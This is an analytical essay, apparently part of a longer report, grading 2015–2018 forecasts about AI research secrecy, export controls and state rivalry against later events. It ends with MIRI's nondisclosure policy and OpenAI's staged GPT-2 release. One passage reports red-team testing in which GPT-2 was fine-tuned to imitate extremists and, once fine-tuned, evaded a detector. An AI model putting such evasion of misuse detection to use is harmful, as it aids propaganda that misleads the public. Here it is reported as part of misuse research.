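# How well did 2010s forecasts about AI secrecy and export controls hold up?

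## The terms of the question and how a forecast is scored

Between 2015 and 2018, several researchers and commentators forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) would stop being an open science. They expected that once governments saw its military and economic value, laboratories would publish less, states would restrict exports and shelter their own companies, and rivalry between countries would become an arms race. AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, but in the late 2010s its researchers shared their work far more freely than that would suggest. The forecasts can now be checked against events up to December 2026.

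### Open research around 2017

Open publication means releasing research papers, and often code, for anyone to read and use. Sutton and Gong (2017) measured how common it was by matching the papers of 63 selective computer science conferences against arXiv, a free online archive where authors post their own work. The share of papers on arXiv was 23% in 2017, up from 1% ten years earlier. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, the share was over 60%. At the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings, authors posted 48% of the accepted papers before peer review ended.

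Companies shared their research as fully as universities did. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), credited the leading developers with "a high but not maximal degree of openness". Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, and the companies gave away software for building machine-learning systems. OpenAI, founded in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, went further. It wrote in its founding statement, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced*, that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code".

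Bostrom also gave a self-interested reason for companies to be open. Able young researchers wanted to make a name among their peers, so a company that forbade publication would have trouble hiring them. This openness depended on the job market and company policy, and a company could end it without breaking any law.

It also had limits at the time, because papers gave readers the idea much more reliably than the means of repeating the experiment. Gundersen and Kjensmo's *State of the Art* (2018) surveyed 400 papers from two large AI conference series between 2013 and 2016. About half of the papers that reported experiments shared data, and none documented everything the survey listed as necessary for another team to reproduce the results.

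The openness was odd for a dual-use technology because the work was general. Bostrom listed autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance among the possible uses of AI, but noted that basic AI research is seldom tied to one application. A government that wanted to withhold only military research would have had trouble identifying which papers to restrict.

### What a developer can withhold

Some of the forecasters wrote of research bodies "going dark", that is, ceasing to publish important work. The phrase is looser than it looks, because a developer can publish one part of an AI system and keep another. Five parts matter here:

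- **Ideas**, which papers set out.
- **Code**, the programs that train a model or run it.
- **Model weights**, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds them can run the model.
- **Training details**, such as the data, where it came from and how people corrected the model's answers.
- **Access** to a model that runs on the developer's own computers.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sorts such components by whether they help outsiders use the model, analyse its risks, or build a copy. The categories overlap because the original training data is useful for both analysis and copying.

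Releases fall all along this range. In examples from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Google kept its Flamingo model entirely internal, while Anthropic lets customers send requests to Claude 4 but doesn't give them its weights. The BigScience project put the weights, data and code of its BLOOM model online with some restrictions on use. Meta's Llama models come with weights and the code to run them, but without the training code. They are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the weights, whether or not the data and training methods are public. A company can publish fewer papers while releasing more weights, or the reverse, so a forecast about "openness" may be right about one and wrong about the other.

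### How a US export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries, firms or people. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on dual-use technology. Its Commerce Control List describes items by their technical characteristics. An exporter finds the item on the list, checks the destination, buyer and intended use, and applies for a licence if the rules require one.

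*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Trade Controls* (Viski, Jones and colleagues, 2020) explains how items traditionally got onto such lists. Experts, usually from several governments, began with a weapon or threat and worked backwards to the commercial goods needed to make it. Governments can also control exports by recipient, with lists of firms and individuals, or by purpose, with "catch-all" rules that require a licence even for an unlisted item if it is going to a weapons programme.

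Sharing knowledge can count as an export even if the knowledge never leaves the country. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities, says that a person "releases" technology by letting foreign nationals inspect equipment or by discussing it with them, in the United States or abroad. Lawyers call such a release inside the country a deemed export, so an engineer in California may need a licence to explain a controlled process to a foreign colleague in the same office.

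These tools work better on some parts of AI than on others. Viski and colleagues found software and data hard to control because both travel over the internet and much of each was already public. Computing hardware, by contrast, is physical, and the control list had covered high-performance computers for decades.

Published information is outside the export control system, with narrow exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files ready for use in making firearms. The rule, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), applies to unclassified technology and software that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. Material qualifies if it is available in a library, presented at an open conference, posted on a public website, or included in a manuscript sent to a journal with the intention of publishing it.

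The exclusion makes practical sense because a licence works by keeping something from particular recipients, and nobody can do that with a paper everyone has. Under it, a researcher who posts an unclassified algorithm online removes that algorithm from export control. This matters for the forecasts because export controls can restrict AI knowledge only where someone is already withholding it, though they can restrict chips without such secrecy.

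### Two precedents, and a directive

The forecasters had two American cases to reason from. In early 1939, just after the discovery of uranium fission, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible and pressed his colleagues to stop publishing. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the attempt from letters and telegrams. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, disliked the idea but agreed to delay his group's papers, and prominent British physicists promised support. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, which was enough to end the scheme. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees, feared for their funding if others published first, and believed that the American press had already printed the main result. Their next paper, in April 1939, led scientists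 in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

The war revived the effort to keep fission research secret. In June 1940, as France fell, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject. The US government's history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, calls the arrangement "a purely voluntary one". When Szilard had sought official help that April, an admiral had suggested that the physicists censor themselves. The secrecy probably hindered German work on a reactor. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor, but he withheld the measurement. German physicists got the measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, which they never had enough of.

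Legislation followed in 1946, when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. Three physicists were still discussing by post whether to publish withheld wartime papers on plutonium, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the Act's central device, a category called "restricted data" that covered all data on making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or generating nuclear power, unless the government had declassified it. The maximum penalty was death.

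It was unclear whether the Act covered ideas that private citizens had worked out for themselves. Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania had just used public sources to write a book that sketched implosion, the still-secret principle of the Nagasaki bomb. Government reviewers immediately saw that telling the physicists exactly which lines to cut would confirm the secret. The physicists eventually agreed to drop the whole section.

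The other case began in the mid-1970s, when university researchers started to invent strong codes. Codes were the business of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications. The NSA also appears in the AI events of 2026. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that in 1977 an NSA employee, writing from a home address, warned the organisers of an engineering symposium that its cryptography papers might violate arms export law. The NSA's director denied any attempt to suppress academic work. The symposium went ahead and the government took no action. At about the same time, the Patent Office put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, then lifted it in June 1978 after protests.

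In 1980, a study group that included the NSA's general counsel looked for a settlement. It rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time, with no duty to take the NSA's advice. By 1982, about 46 papers had gone through this process. The NSA raised concerns about two, and the parties settled both. Davida, the group's one dissenter, thought a voluntary system might be the first step to a compulsory one. The NSA, by contrast, worried that a single "blockbuster" paper would slip past.

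Wallerstein gave reasons to doubt that the arrangement would work elsewhere. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and the agency reading them understood the subject thoroughly. Machine learning produced far more papers. In Sutton and Gong's data, the International Conference on Machine Learning alone accepted 427 in 2017.

The Reagan administration chose openness for university science in general. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) followed an expert study that found open scientific communication played only a minor part in the flow of American technology to the Soviet Union. The directive keeps the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, and it must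 consider doing so before awarding the grant. The directive makes an exception for restrictions in existing statutes, and *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum left a loophole.

For AI, the directive's larger gap is its scope. It covers federally funded research at universities and laboratories, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial development. It therefore did not cover much of the corporate work that made AI look so open in 2017.

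### Scoring a forecast

The nuclear case shows why scoring a forecast as simply "right" or "wrong" is too crude. Suppose someone had forecast in January 1939 that, by the end of that year, the US government would order physicists to stop publishing on fission because it feared a German bomb. The outcomes used to score this hypothetical forecast come from Weart.

| Part | Forecast | Outcome | Grade |
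|---|---|---|---|
| Event: what happened | American publication on fission stops | It stopped | Right |
| Date: when | By the end of 1939 | June 1940 | About six months early |
| Cause: why | Fear of a German bomb | Fear of a German bomb | Right |
| Instrument: by what means | Government order | Voluntary review by physicists and editors | Wrong |

The same four grades apply to the AI forecasts, where the instrument may be a law, an official request or a company's own choice. The grades matter most when a predicted event happens for an unexpected reason. If a company stops publishing to protect its profits, a forecast of military secrecy is right about the event but wrong about the cause. The cause is also the hardest to grade, because companies and governments choose which of their reasons to make public.

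Grading a forecast requires a resolution, which is a decision about whether the event happened, made under rules fixed in advance. Forecasts in ordinary prose rarely come with such rules, so a grader has to decide what words like "soon" or "closed" mean, and some of those choices are debatable.

Where a forecaster gave a probability, the Brier score measures how far off it was:

Brier score = (p − o)²

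A forecast's score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives 70% to an event that then happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event had not happened, the score would have been 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. For a question with several possible answers, the scorer adds up the squared gaps for all the answers. Some scorers treat "yes" and "no" as two answers, which doubles the 0.09 to 0.18, so scores can be compared only if they were calculated the same way.

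A single score is weak evidence of skill, because events correctly given a 70% chance should still fail to happen about three times in ten. The measure is more useful over many questions, or for a crowd forecast, which combines the probabilities given by many forecasters on one platform. Even then, it covers only what the question specified, usually an event and a deadline. Unless the question also specified a cause and an instrument, those still need to be graded by hand.

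## What was forecast between 2015 and 2018

The main texts from these years forecast that some laboratories would hold back some work, mostly to keep it from criminals and terrorists, and that governments would protect AI companies and spend far more on AI. None flatly stated the broader claim that military use would end the open publication of AI research. Few gave a date and none gave a probability, so a grader can't calculate Brier scores and has to work from the wording.

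### From advice to forecasts

In 2015 and 2016, people argued mainly about whether AI research should be open, and much less about whether it would stay open. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of the research to open and which to close so that AI stays safe and beneficial. Her post for the Future of Life Institute followed a year of discussion that included OpenAI's launch, an exchange of blog posts and Bostrom's paper. Even people who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness. Many feared that a few people or organizations would end up with the power to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work.

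Bostrom's paper, first released in 2016 as a technical report for an Oxford institute, is part of that debate. It weighs the effects of openness but does not predict that laboratories will become less open. Some of its arguments can still be read as conditional forecasts relevant to what happened later.

Bostrom reasoned that if advanced AI is far off, whatever a laboratory publishes now will have spread widely before it matters, so early openness has few drawbacks. A project could start open and switch to secrecy "at the appropriate time". But he recognized that if a laboratory can reverse its openness, outsiders have no reason to treat that openness as a binding promise to share the benefits.

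Bostrom argued that if every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences between them are in computing power and data. He thought computing power was "somewhat possible for governments to control", whereas any small group might make a breakthrough in algorithms. This implies that the more open research is, the more a government that wants influence over AI will focus on hardware. Bostrom didn't present that as a prediction, and he was comparing kinds of influence over the future, not export policies.

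He thought openness could make nationalisation more or less likely, depending on what a company shared. Disclosing what its systems can do would show a government when to step in, but publishing its science and code would leave the government less to seize, because people in other countries would already have the same material.

OpenAI's founders had also left themselves room to become less open. In January 2016 co-founder Greg Brockman said that the organisation's mission was its only fixed goal and that everything else, including openness, was a tactic. He could imagine OpenAI writing proprietary code if an important collaboration with a company required it, though only as a very rare exception. Two years later OpenAI forecast that it would become less open.

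### Why laboratories would withhold research

In most of the forecasts about secrecy, the reason given was misuse. In February 2017, experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met at a workshop in Oxford to discuss malicious uses of AI. Their report came out a year later and covered technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years. They observed that AI researchers who withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property, for example to stop a rival from publishing first, and asked whether security should become a reason too.

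"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) suggested several ways to limit openness in AI research. Researchers in sensitive areas, such as computer security, might assess a paper's risks before publishing it. A company could let customers use a system without showing them how it works. Organisations that met certain standards might share risky results only with each other. These suggestions should not be graded as predictions, because the report presented them all as questions for further study and said that risk assessment before publication might be premature.

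Their actual, more general forecast was that developers and regulators would become more aware that AI is a dual-use technology, and that this would lead to more limits on access to powerful AI. They had little faith that limits on code alone would work, since some people would ignore the rules and a well-funded attacker could steal what it wanted.

OpenAI noted in its April 2018 charter that it published most of its research, but wrote that "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It gave no date beyond "in the future" and didn't say how large the reduction would be. It also didn't specify whether "security" meant national security, protection from hackers, or both. OpenAI expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important, so the forecast was partly about a change in what it would publish.

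OpenAI was forecasting its own conduct and could make the forecast come true whenever it liked. The event was therefore easy to predict, and it is hard to check whether it happened for the stated reason. A reasonable test of the event itself is whether OpenAI stopped publishing most of its AI research.

The investor Ian Hogarth, in *AI Nationalism* (June 2018), applied the idea to the whole field. He thought "the most likely outcome" was that "certain key machine learning research ceases to be shared in the public domain". His reason was that sharing it could help terrorist cells and rogue states, mainly with cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

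His argument rests on the idea that a weapon can be much harder to invent than to copy. He quoted a book on cyberwar that discusses Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Building Stuxnet may have needed the best team in the world, but its release gave everyone else the design. A published AI method could likewise be hard to invent and easy for others to use. That is a good reason to withhold an attack tool, but a weaker reason to withhold basic research, given how general that work was.

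Hogarth described international rivalry as a possible effect of secrecy. If laboratories or countries kept some of their research secret, he wrote, "a Cold War dynamic could emerge" that would reward the largest and most established states and companies.

Bostrom had a small model that shows why secrecy would favour size. Suppose that building an AI takes k key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. A lone researcher who works for y years finds a particular idea with probability p, and a group of n researchers who share their results finds it with probability q:

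p = 1 − e^(−r·y)

q = 1 − e^(−r·n·y)

The lone researcher needs all k ideas to succeed and has probability p^k of getting them, while the group has probability q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed, and that ratio grows with k.

In an invented example, r is 0.1, y is 5 years and n is 10 people. The lone researcher has a 39% chance of finding any one idea, and the group has 99%. If the AI needs five ideas and nobody else publishes any of them, the lone researcher has about a 1% chance of success and the group about 97%. If other people have already published four of the five, the chances rise to 39% and 99%. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it supports Hogarth's claim that secrecy would strengthen whoever was already big.

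Later in June 2018, two investors published *State of AI Report 2018* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2018), a long set of slides on the field that included eight predictions for the next 12 months. The eighth, in the original slides (State of AI, 2018), was that a major research institution would go dark by "refraining from publishing key work in the open due to geopolitical concerns". This prediction gave rivalry between states as the reason for secrecy, whereas Hogarth's essay earlier that month had given malicious actors as the reason and rivalry as the result. The prediction is a single line on a slide with no supporting argument, so it is unclear whether Hogarth had changed his mind, Benaich saw it differently, or they chose the words quickly.

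This is the closest that any of these writers came to the strong claim, but it still falls far short of it. It concerns one institution, and "geopolitical" could cover trade and industrial policy as well as military matters. An institution could fulfill the forecast by withholding a single important result, but only if it did so for geopolitical reasons and somebody could tell that it had.

### What governments would do

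Forecasts about governments were bolder. In July 2017 Harvard's Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan. They ranked future AI with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology as a potential force in national security, and looked for lessons in those four earlier cases.

Allen and Chan concluded that governments would consider radical policies for AI, "perhaps as radical as those considered in the early decades of nuclear weapons", and that some would enact them. They drew a lesson about bans from aviation. Fear of bombing from the air led to a treaty in 1899, but states soon abandoned their restraint, and the treaty did not prevent air war in the First World War. They expected AI to be just as tempting for warfare and espionage, and thought it "likely impossible" to prevent wider military use.

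Allen and Chan came closest to arguing for export controls in their jet engine example. Britain sold the Rolls-Royce Nene to the Soviet Union in the 1940s, and Soviet engineers copied it for their fighters. Allen and Chan used the case to show that failing to recognise a dual-use technology can lead to deaths. In their biological weapons example, by contrast, the United States moved from aggressive development to voluntary restraint as the weapons became cheaper and simpler.

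Allen and Chan based their forecast on four cases that led to policies too different to support a precise prediction. Their forecast is vague, since almost any large government programme could count as an extraordinary measure. Their recommendations were much milder than their prediction, and none of the 11 in the Belfer Center summary would restrict publication or exports. They wanted more public money for basic AI research and a study of which military uses to limit by treaty. The only task they gave the NSA by name, shared with the US standards agency, was to look for ways to counter AI-made forgeries.

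Hogarth was more specific about what states would do. He listed nine actions, roughly from most to least common over the previous decade. The first five were funding research, shaping standards, subsidising venture capital, investing directly in companies and becoming their customers. The next three were blocking foreign takeovers, foreign investment and partnerships with foreign companies, and nationalising AI companies came last. He expected "a lot more activity at the bottom of the list" within a few years.

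A fair grader would count an increase in blocked takeovers as Hogarth's forecast and nationalisation as a possibility he raised, although his wording, read literally, includes nationalisation. His supporting argument is about takeovers, which he thought political leaders might want to block "or perhaps even" reverse. His main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether Britain should buy it back and clearly liked the idea, but he did not predict that Britain would do it. He complained that the government of the day would do nothing if a foreign giant bid for another leading British AI company.

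Hogarth's prediction that more takeovers would be blocked was also fairly safe by then, because it extended an existing trend. In January 2018 France announced that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval. The United States was making greater use of its Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and in March President Trump blocked a $117 billion takeover of the chip designer Qualcomm. Hogarth listed these events himself.

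Hogarth also forecast an "accelerated arms race". He meant this mostly as a metaphor for competition in which an actor's gains depend partly on its strength relative to others, and only a smaller part concerned actual weapons. Subsidies and national plans therefore count as evidence for his forecast, even if no army uses the results. There were already signs of such competition. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, pointed to China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to President Putin's remark in 2017 that the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world". Both are statements of ambition, and neither implies that scientists would have to stop publishing.

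Hogarth's easiest claim to test is that the US government would bring no antitrust case against Google or Amazon, since "for now" it would put its rivalry with China first. As evidence he quoted a warning that breaking up American technology companies would strengthen Chinese ones, from notes that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had prepared for a Senate hearing. The notes show how Facebook hoped to persuade politicians, but they are poor evidence that the politicians would agree.

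Hogarth firmly believed that government spending on AI was tiny compared with what was coming. He cited a McKinsey estimate that the largest technology companies had spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016. Britain was planning about £500 million of public money over several years. He asked what would happen if it spent something closer to its annual defence budget of £45 billion, or 90 times as much. His model was the Manhattan Project, which grew from no staff in 1941 to over 100,000 people within three years, by which time it had spent $25 billion in 2016 dollars.

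Hogarth wrote that if states did move on that scale, investment in AI research and commercialisation "could be 10-100X what it is today". Based on the McKinsey figure, that would be between $200 billion and $3 trillion a year. Because the forecast depends on states acting, investment could reach that range and Hogarth would still be wrong about the cause if companies provided most of the money.

Forecasters saw chips as China's weak point. Hogarth noted that China spent $260 billion a year importing semiconductor products, more than it spent on oil, and that its chip companies were far smaller than the leaders in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. He inferred that Taiwan and the Korean peninsula would become even more contentious in American and Chinese foreign policy. Benaich and Hogarth predicted that within 12 months, access to Taiwanese and South Korean semiconductor companies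 would become "an explicit part of the trade war" between the United States and China.

That is the closest either text comes to forecasting chip export controls, but the match is loose. "Access" might mean buying the companies' chips or buying the companies themselves. The second reading was more natural in 2018, when the dispute was largely about Chinese attempts to acquire foreign chipmakers and the United States responded through CFIUS. Neither Hogarth's essay nor the predictions he made with Benaich describe a government requiring a licence to sell AI chips to China.

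Their remaining prediction about state power had the clearest terms: the government of a country in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, would block an American or Chinese technology company from acquiring a leading machine-learning company worth more than $100 million. An American veto of a Chinese bid would count, since the United States is an OECD member. Although State of AI expected a government to block such a deal, the same list predicted that American and Chinese companies would spend more than $5 billion on European machine-learning companies in the same 12 months. Both could happen, but the authors evidently did not expect protectionism to shut foreign buyers out of Europe within a year.

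### The case for continued openness

None of these writers set out the opposite forecast in full, but they supplied most of the argument for it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the report from the Oxford workshop, noted that other groups often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks. Bostrom pointed out that ideas also spread when staff and interns change employers. A laboratory that withholds a result may therefore gain only a short lead, and lose the credit if a rival publishes first. Joliot's group in Paris had feared losing credit in this way in 1939.

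Much of the research also took place abroad, where American secrecy would not have restricted it. Hogarth cited an estimate by Andrew Moore, a computer science dean, that Chinese researchers' share of papers submitted to big AI conferences had risen from 5% to 50% in a decade.

Researchers could also make secrecy harder to impose. Bostrom had argued that the most able researchers wanted to publish, and Hogarth guessed that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of AI. People that scarce could bargain with their employers. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against the company's work for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The employees objected to "warfare technologies", not secrecy, but an employer that gave way over military work might well hesitate to impose secrecy.

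Companies also led the field, rather than armies. The US government spent $1.2 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2016. McKinsey estimated that the big technology companies spent about 17 to 25 times as much that year. A government can classify work that it pays for, but it has much less control over other work. The companies also had investors around the world. The South African group Naspers, for example, owned a third of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. From 2016 to 2017, the number of Chinese-backed investments in American startups rose from 19 to 31, and the number of American-backed investments in Chinese startups rose from 5 to 20.

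Bostrom thought companies could profit from giving their work away, as when a software firm distributes a program for free and earns money from consulting and support. He also thought openness could become self-sustaining. If it became a norm, or if companies made promises they couldn't easily break, later, more advanced systems might be open as well. Researchers used to openness might also resist control by governments or their own employers.

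This is a strong case, at least for papers and over a few years, but it is weaker for the other parts of an AI system. A competent group can reproduce an algorithm from a short description, but it can't reproduce model weights that way if training them takes more computing power than it has, and it can't reproduce an advanced chip at all. By Bostrom's own reasoning, the free spread of ideas makes hardware more attractive to control.

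The argument from talent is also incomplete, because it works only while at least one leading employer lets people publish. If all of them became more secretive together, researchers who wanted the best computers and colleagues couldn't find them at a more open employer.

The role of companies in AI research makes military secrecy less likely, but a company can stop publishing for its own reasons, without any law or official request. The workshop report recognized that intellectual property was already the usual reason for withholding AI results, and Brockman had allowed for proprietary code. Yet nobody in these texts forecast that commercial rivalry would close the field. They argued about whether security would override openness and wrote much less about profit.

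Hogarth took the international ties seriously. He quoted the investment figures himself, from Jeffrey Ding's study of Chinese AI policy, and admitted that viewing everything through the interests of states was a weakness. But he argued that AI would disrupt economies and armies so severely that governments would have to put their own citizens first. That argument depended on how powerful AI would become, which two years of investment data could not settle.

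### The claims to be scored

The table splits each claim into the parts needed to grade it. The writers gave no numbers, so the last column records how firmly they stated each claim. Bostrom's entry is a conditional argument, included because it concerns control of hardware.

| No. | Source | Event | Date | Cause | Instrument | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bostrom, 2016–17 | Computing power matters more to who leads in AI | None | Open research gives everyone the same algorithms | Governments can partly control computing power | Conditional |
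| 2 | Belfer Center, July 2017 | Some governments adopt extraordinary AI policies | None | AI transforms national security | Unspecified | Flat |
| 3 | Belfer Center, July 2017 | Military use of AI expands | None | Uses in war and espionage are too tempting | Military adoption, with bans failing | Likely |
| 4 | Oxford workshop, February 2018 | Limits on access to powerful AI increase | None | Developers and regulators recognise dual use | Unspecified | Expected |
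| 5 | OpenAI, April 2018 | OpenAI publishes less of its research | "In the future" | Safety and security | Company choice | Expected |
| 6 | Hogarth, June 2018 | Certain key research leaves the public domain | None | Fear of malicious actors | Choice of laboratories, companies or states | Most likely |
| 7 | Hogarth, June 2018 | An AI arms race, mostly figurative, speeds up | None | Economic and military advantage | State funding and protection | Flat |
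| 8 | Hogarth, June 2018 | States block more takeovers, investments and partnerships; nationalisation is possible | "Next few years" | National advantage | Government veto or purchase | Flat on blocking, open on nationalisation |
| 9 | Hogarth, June 2018 | No US antitrust action against Google or Amazon | "For now" | Rivalry with China | Government restraint | Flat |
| 10 | Hogarth, June 2018 | Government AI spending rises greatly; total investment may reach 10–100 times its level | None | States realise what is at stake | Public spending | Flat on spending, conditional on the multiple |
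| 11 | Hogarth, June 2018 | Taiwan and Korea become more contentious in US and Chinese policy | None | China's dependence on foreign chips | Unspecified | Tentative |
| 12 | Benaich and Hogarth, June 2018 | A major research institution withholds key work | 29 June 2019 | Geopolitical concerns | Institution's choice | Flat |
| 13 | Benaich and Hogarth, June 2018 | Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies enters the US–China trade war | 29 June 2019 | US–China trade conflict | Unspecified | Flat |
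| 14 | Benaich and Hogarth, June 2018 | An OECD government blocks a US or Chinese takeover of a machine-learning company worth over $100 million | 29 June 2019 | None given | Government veto | Flat |

Only the last three claims have deadlines, so only they could clearly fail by running out of time. In *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), State of AI graded its own claims, counting claim 12 as a hit and claims 13 and 14 as misses. An undated claim such as claim 6 can come true or stay open but can hardly be wrong, so it should earn less credit if it comes true.

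The claims about secrecy also overlap. Hogarth quoted OpenAI's charter as the clearest statement of the thinking behind claim 6, referred his readers to the Oxford workshop's report, and co-wrote claim 12. If laboratories did withhold research for the reasons given in claims 4 to 6, that would count as one success rather than three independent ones, because the claims reflect a line of thought that several people shared in early 2018.

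## The first withheld AI research, 2018 to 2020

Within eight months of the June 2018 forecasts, two AI research organisations announced they would hold back work of a kind they had usually published. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep highly capable AI safe. The other was OpenAI, which withheld the full version of its text-writing model GPT-2. State of AI later cited both as proof that a major institution had gone dark over geopolitical concerns. Both withheld research, but neither gave rivalry between states as the reason.

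### MIRI's policy

In November 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Executive director Nate Soares explained the decision in MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*.

One reason for withholding safety research was that it might speed up AI in general. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to aim a powerful AI system at a chosen goal. Some insights might be like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors without making any calculation faster. Others might be like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can recognise a picture of a cat, even though it can't do this on its own. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind an insight would be, so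 he favoured long delays before publication.

Soares's other reasons concerned how researchers work. Staff said they shied away from ideas that might prove dangerous, because they felt they had to check each one before discussing it, and that they thought more freely in closed meetings. Soares also believed that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took a lot of time and did them little good. The evidence for all this was MIRI's impression of its own productivity, which outsiders could not check.

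Bostrom saw few drawbacks to early openness if advanced AI was far off. But Soares thought a long wait made publication riskier, because other researchers would have more time to turn MIRI's ideas into more capable AI. They were considering different drawbacks. Sharing results with everyone gives nobody a lead, but it can still bring dangerous AI closer.

MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get feedback and raise money. These concerns had kept it from adopting such a policy for years, until its finances improved. Axios (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the move would at least generate data on its consequences. Less than three months later, OpenAI began its own experiment with withholding research.

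### GPT-2, stage by stage

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could often continue for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI built four versions, which differed in their number of parameters, or weights. On 14 February 2019 it released the smallest, along with a technical paper and code for generating text. It withheld the other three sets of weights, the training code and the dataset.

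*Better language models and their implications* (2019) said OpenAI was withholding the model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, post abuse on social media, or automate spam and phishing. OpenAI quoted its charter's forecast that it would publish less and suggested that this might be an early case. It acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model, so it expected mainly to gain time for discussion.

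*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the full sequence. OpenAI first reported the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but the table uses its later figures.

| Month in 2019 | Version released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
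| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Stronger detector, updated report |

In February 2019, OpenAI said it was not releasing the trained GPT-2 model and would discuss the strategy again in six months. It did not call its approach a "staged release" until May, when it said it would publish progressively larger versions while watching their effects. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. OpenAI had at first seemed to be refusing to publish the model, but it ended up delaying the full release by nine months.

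Between stages of the release, OpenAI gave four outside groups access to the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. In one group of participants, 72% judged the samples credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, so the test showed the model at its best.

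The Cornell team then replaced the human selection with an automatic filter and scored credibility out of 10. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports scores of 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small final gain as a reason to release the largest model. But this reasoning compares each model only with the one already public, so a developer could use it to justify a long series of releases even if the last model was far more dangerous than the first.

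A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested deliberate misuse of GPT-2 by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of texts, to imitate white supremacists, jihadists, Marxist-Leninists and anarchists. The researchers then had each version complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The results mostly matched the intended ideology, though the white supremacist version once attacked Christianity for several lines. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to catch.

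OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest model, in a test where half the samples were human writing. OpenAI estimated that a usable system would need 99.9% or more. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human posts would flag 50,000 out of every million.

OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse but no evidence that anyone was writing software for it. They attributed the discussion to press coverage of the launch, and it had declined by mid-May. They couldn't see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, although they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Their finding of "minimal evidence of misuse" therefore applies mainly to amateurs who talk in public.

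To get access, partners had to agree to submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. The NSA had less power under the 1980 cryptography arrangement, because authors could ignore its advice.

### The replications

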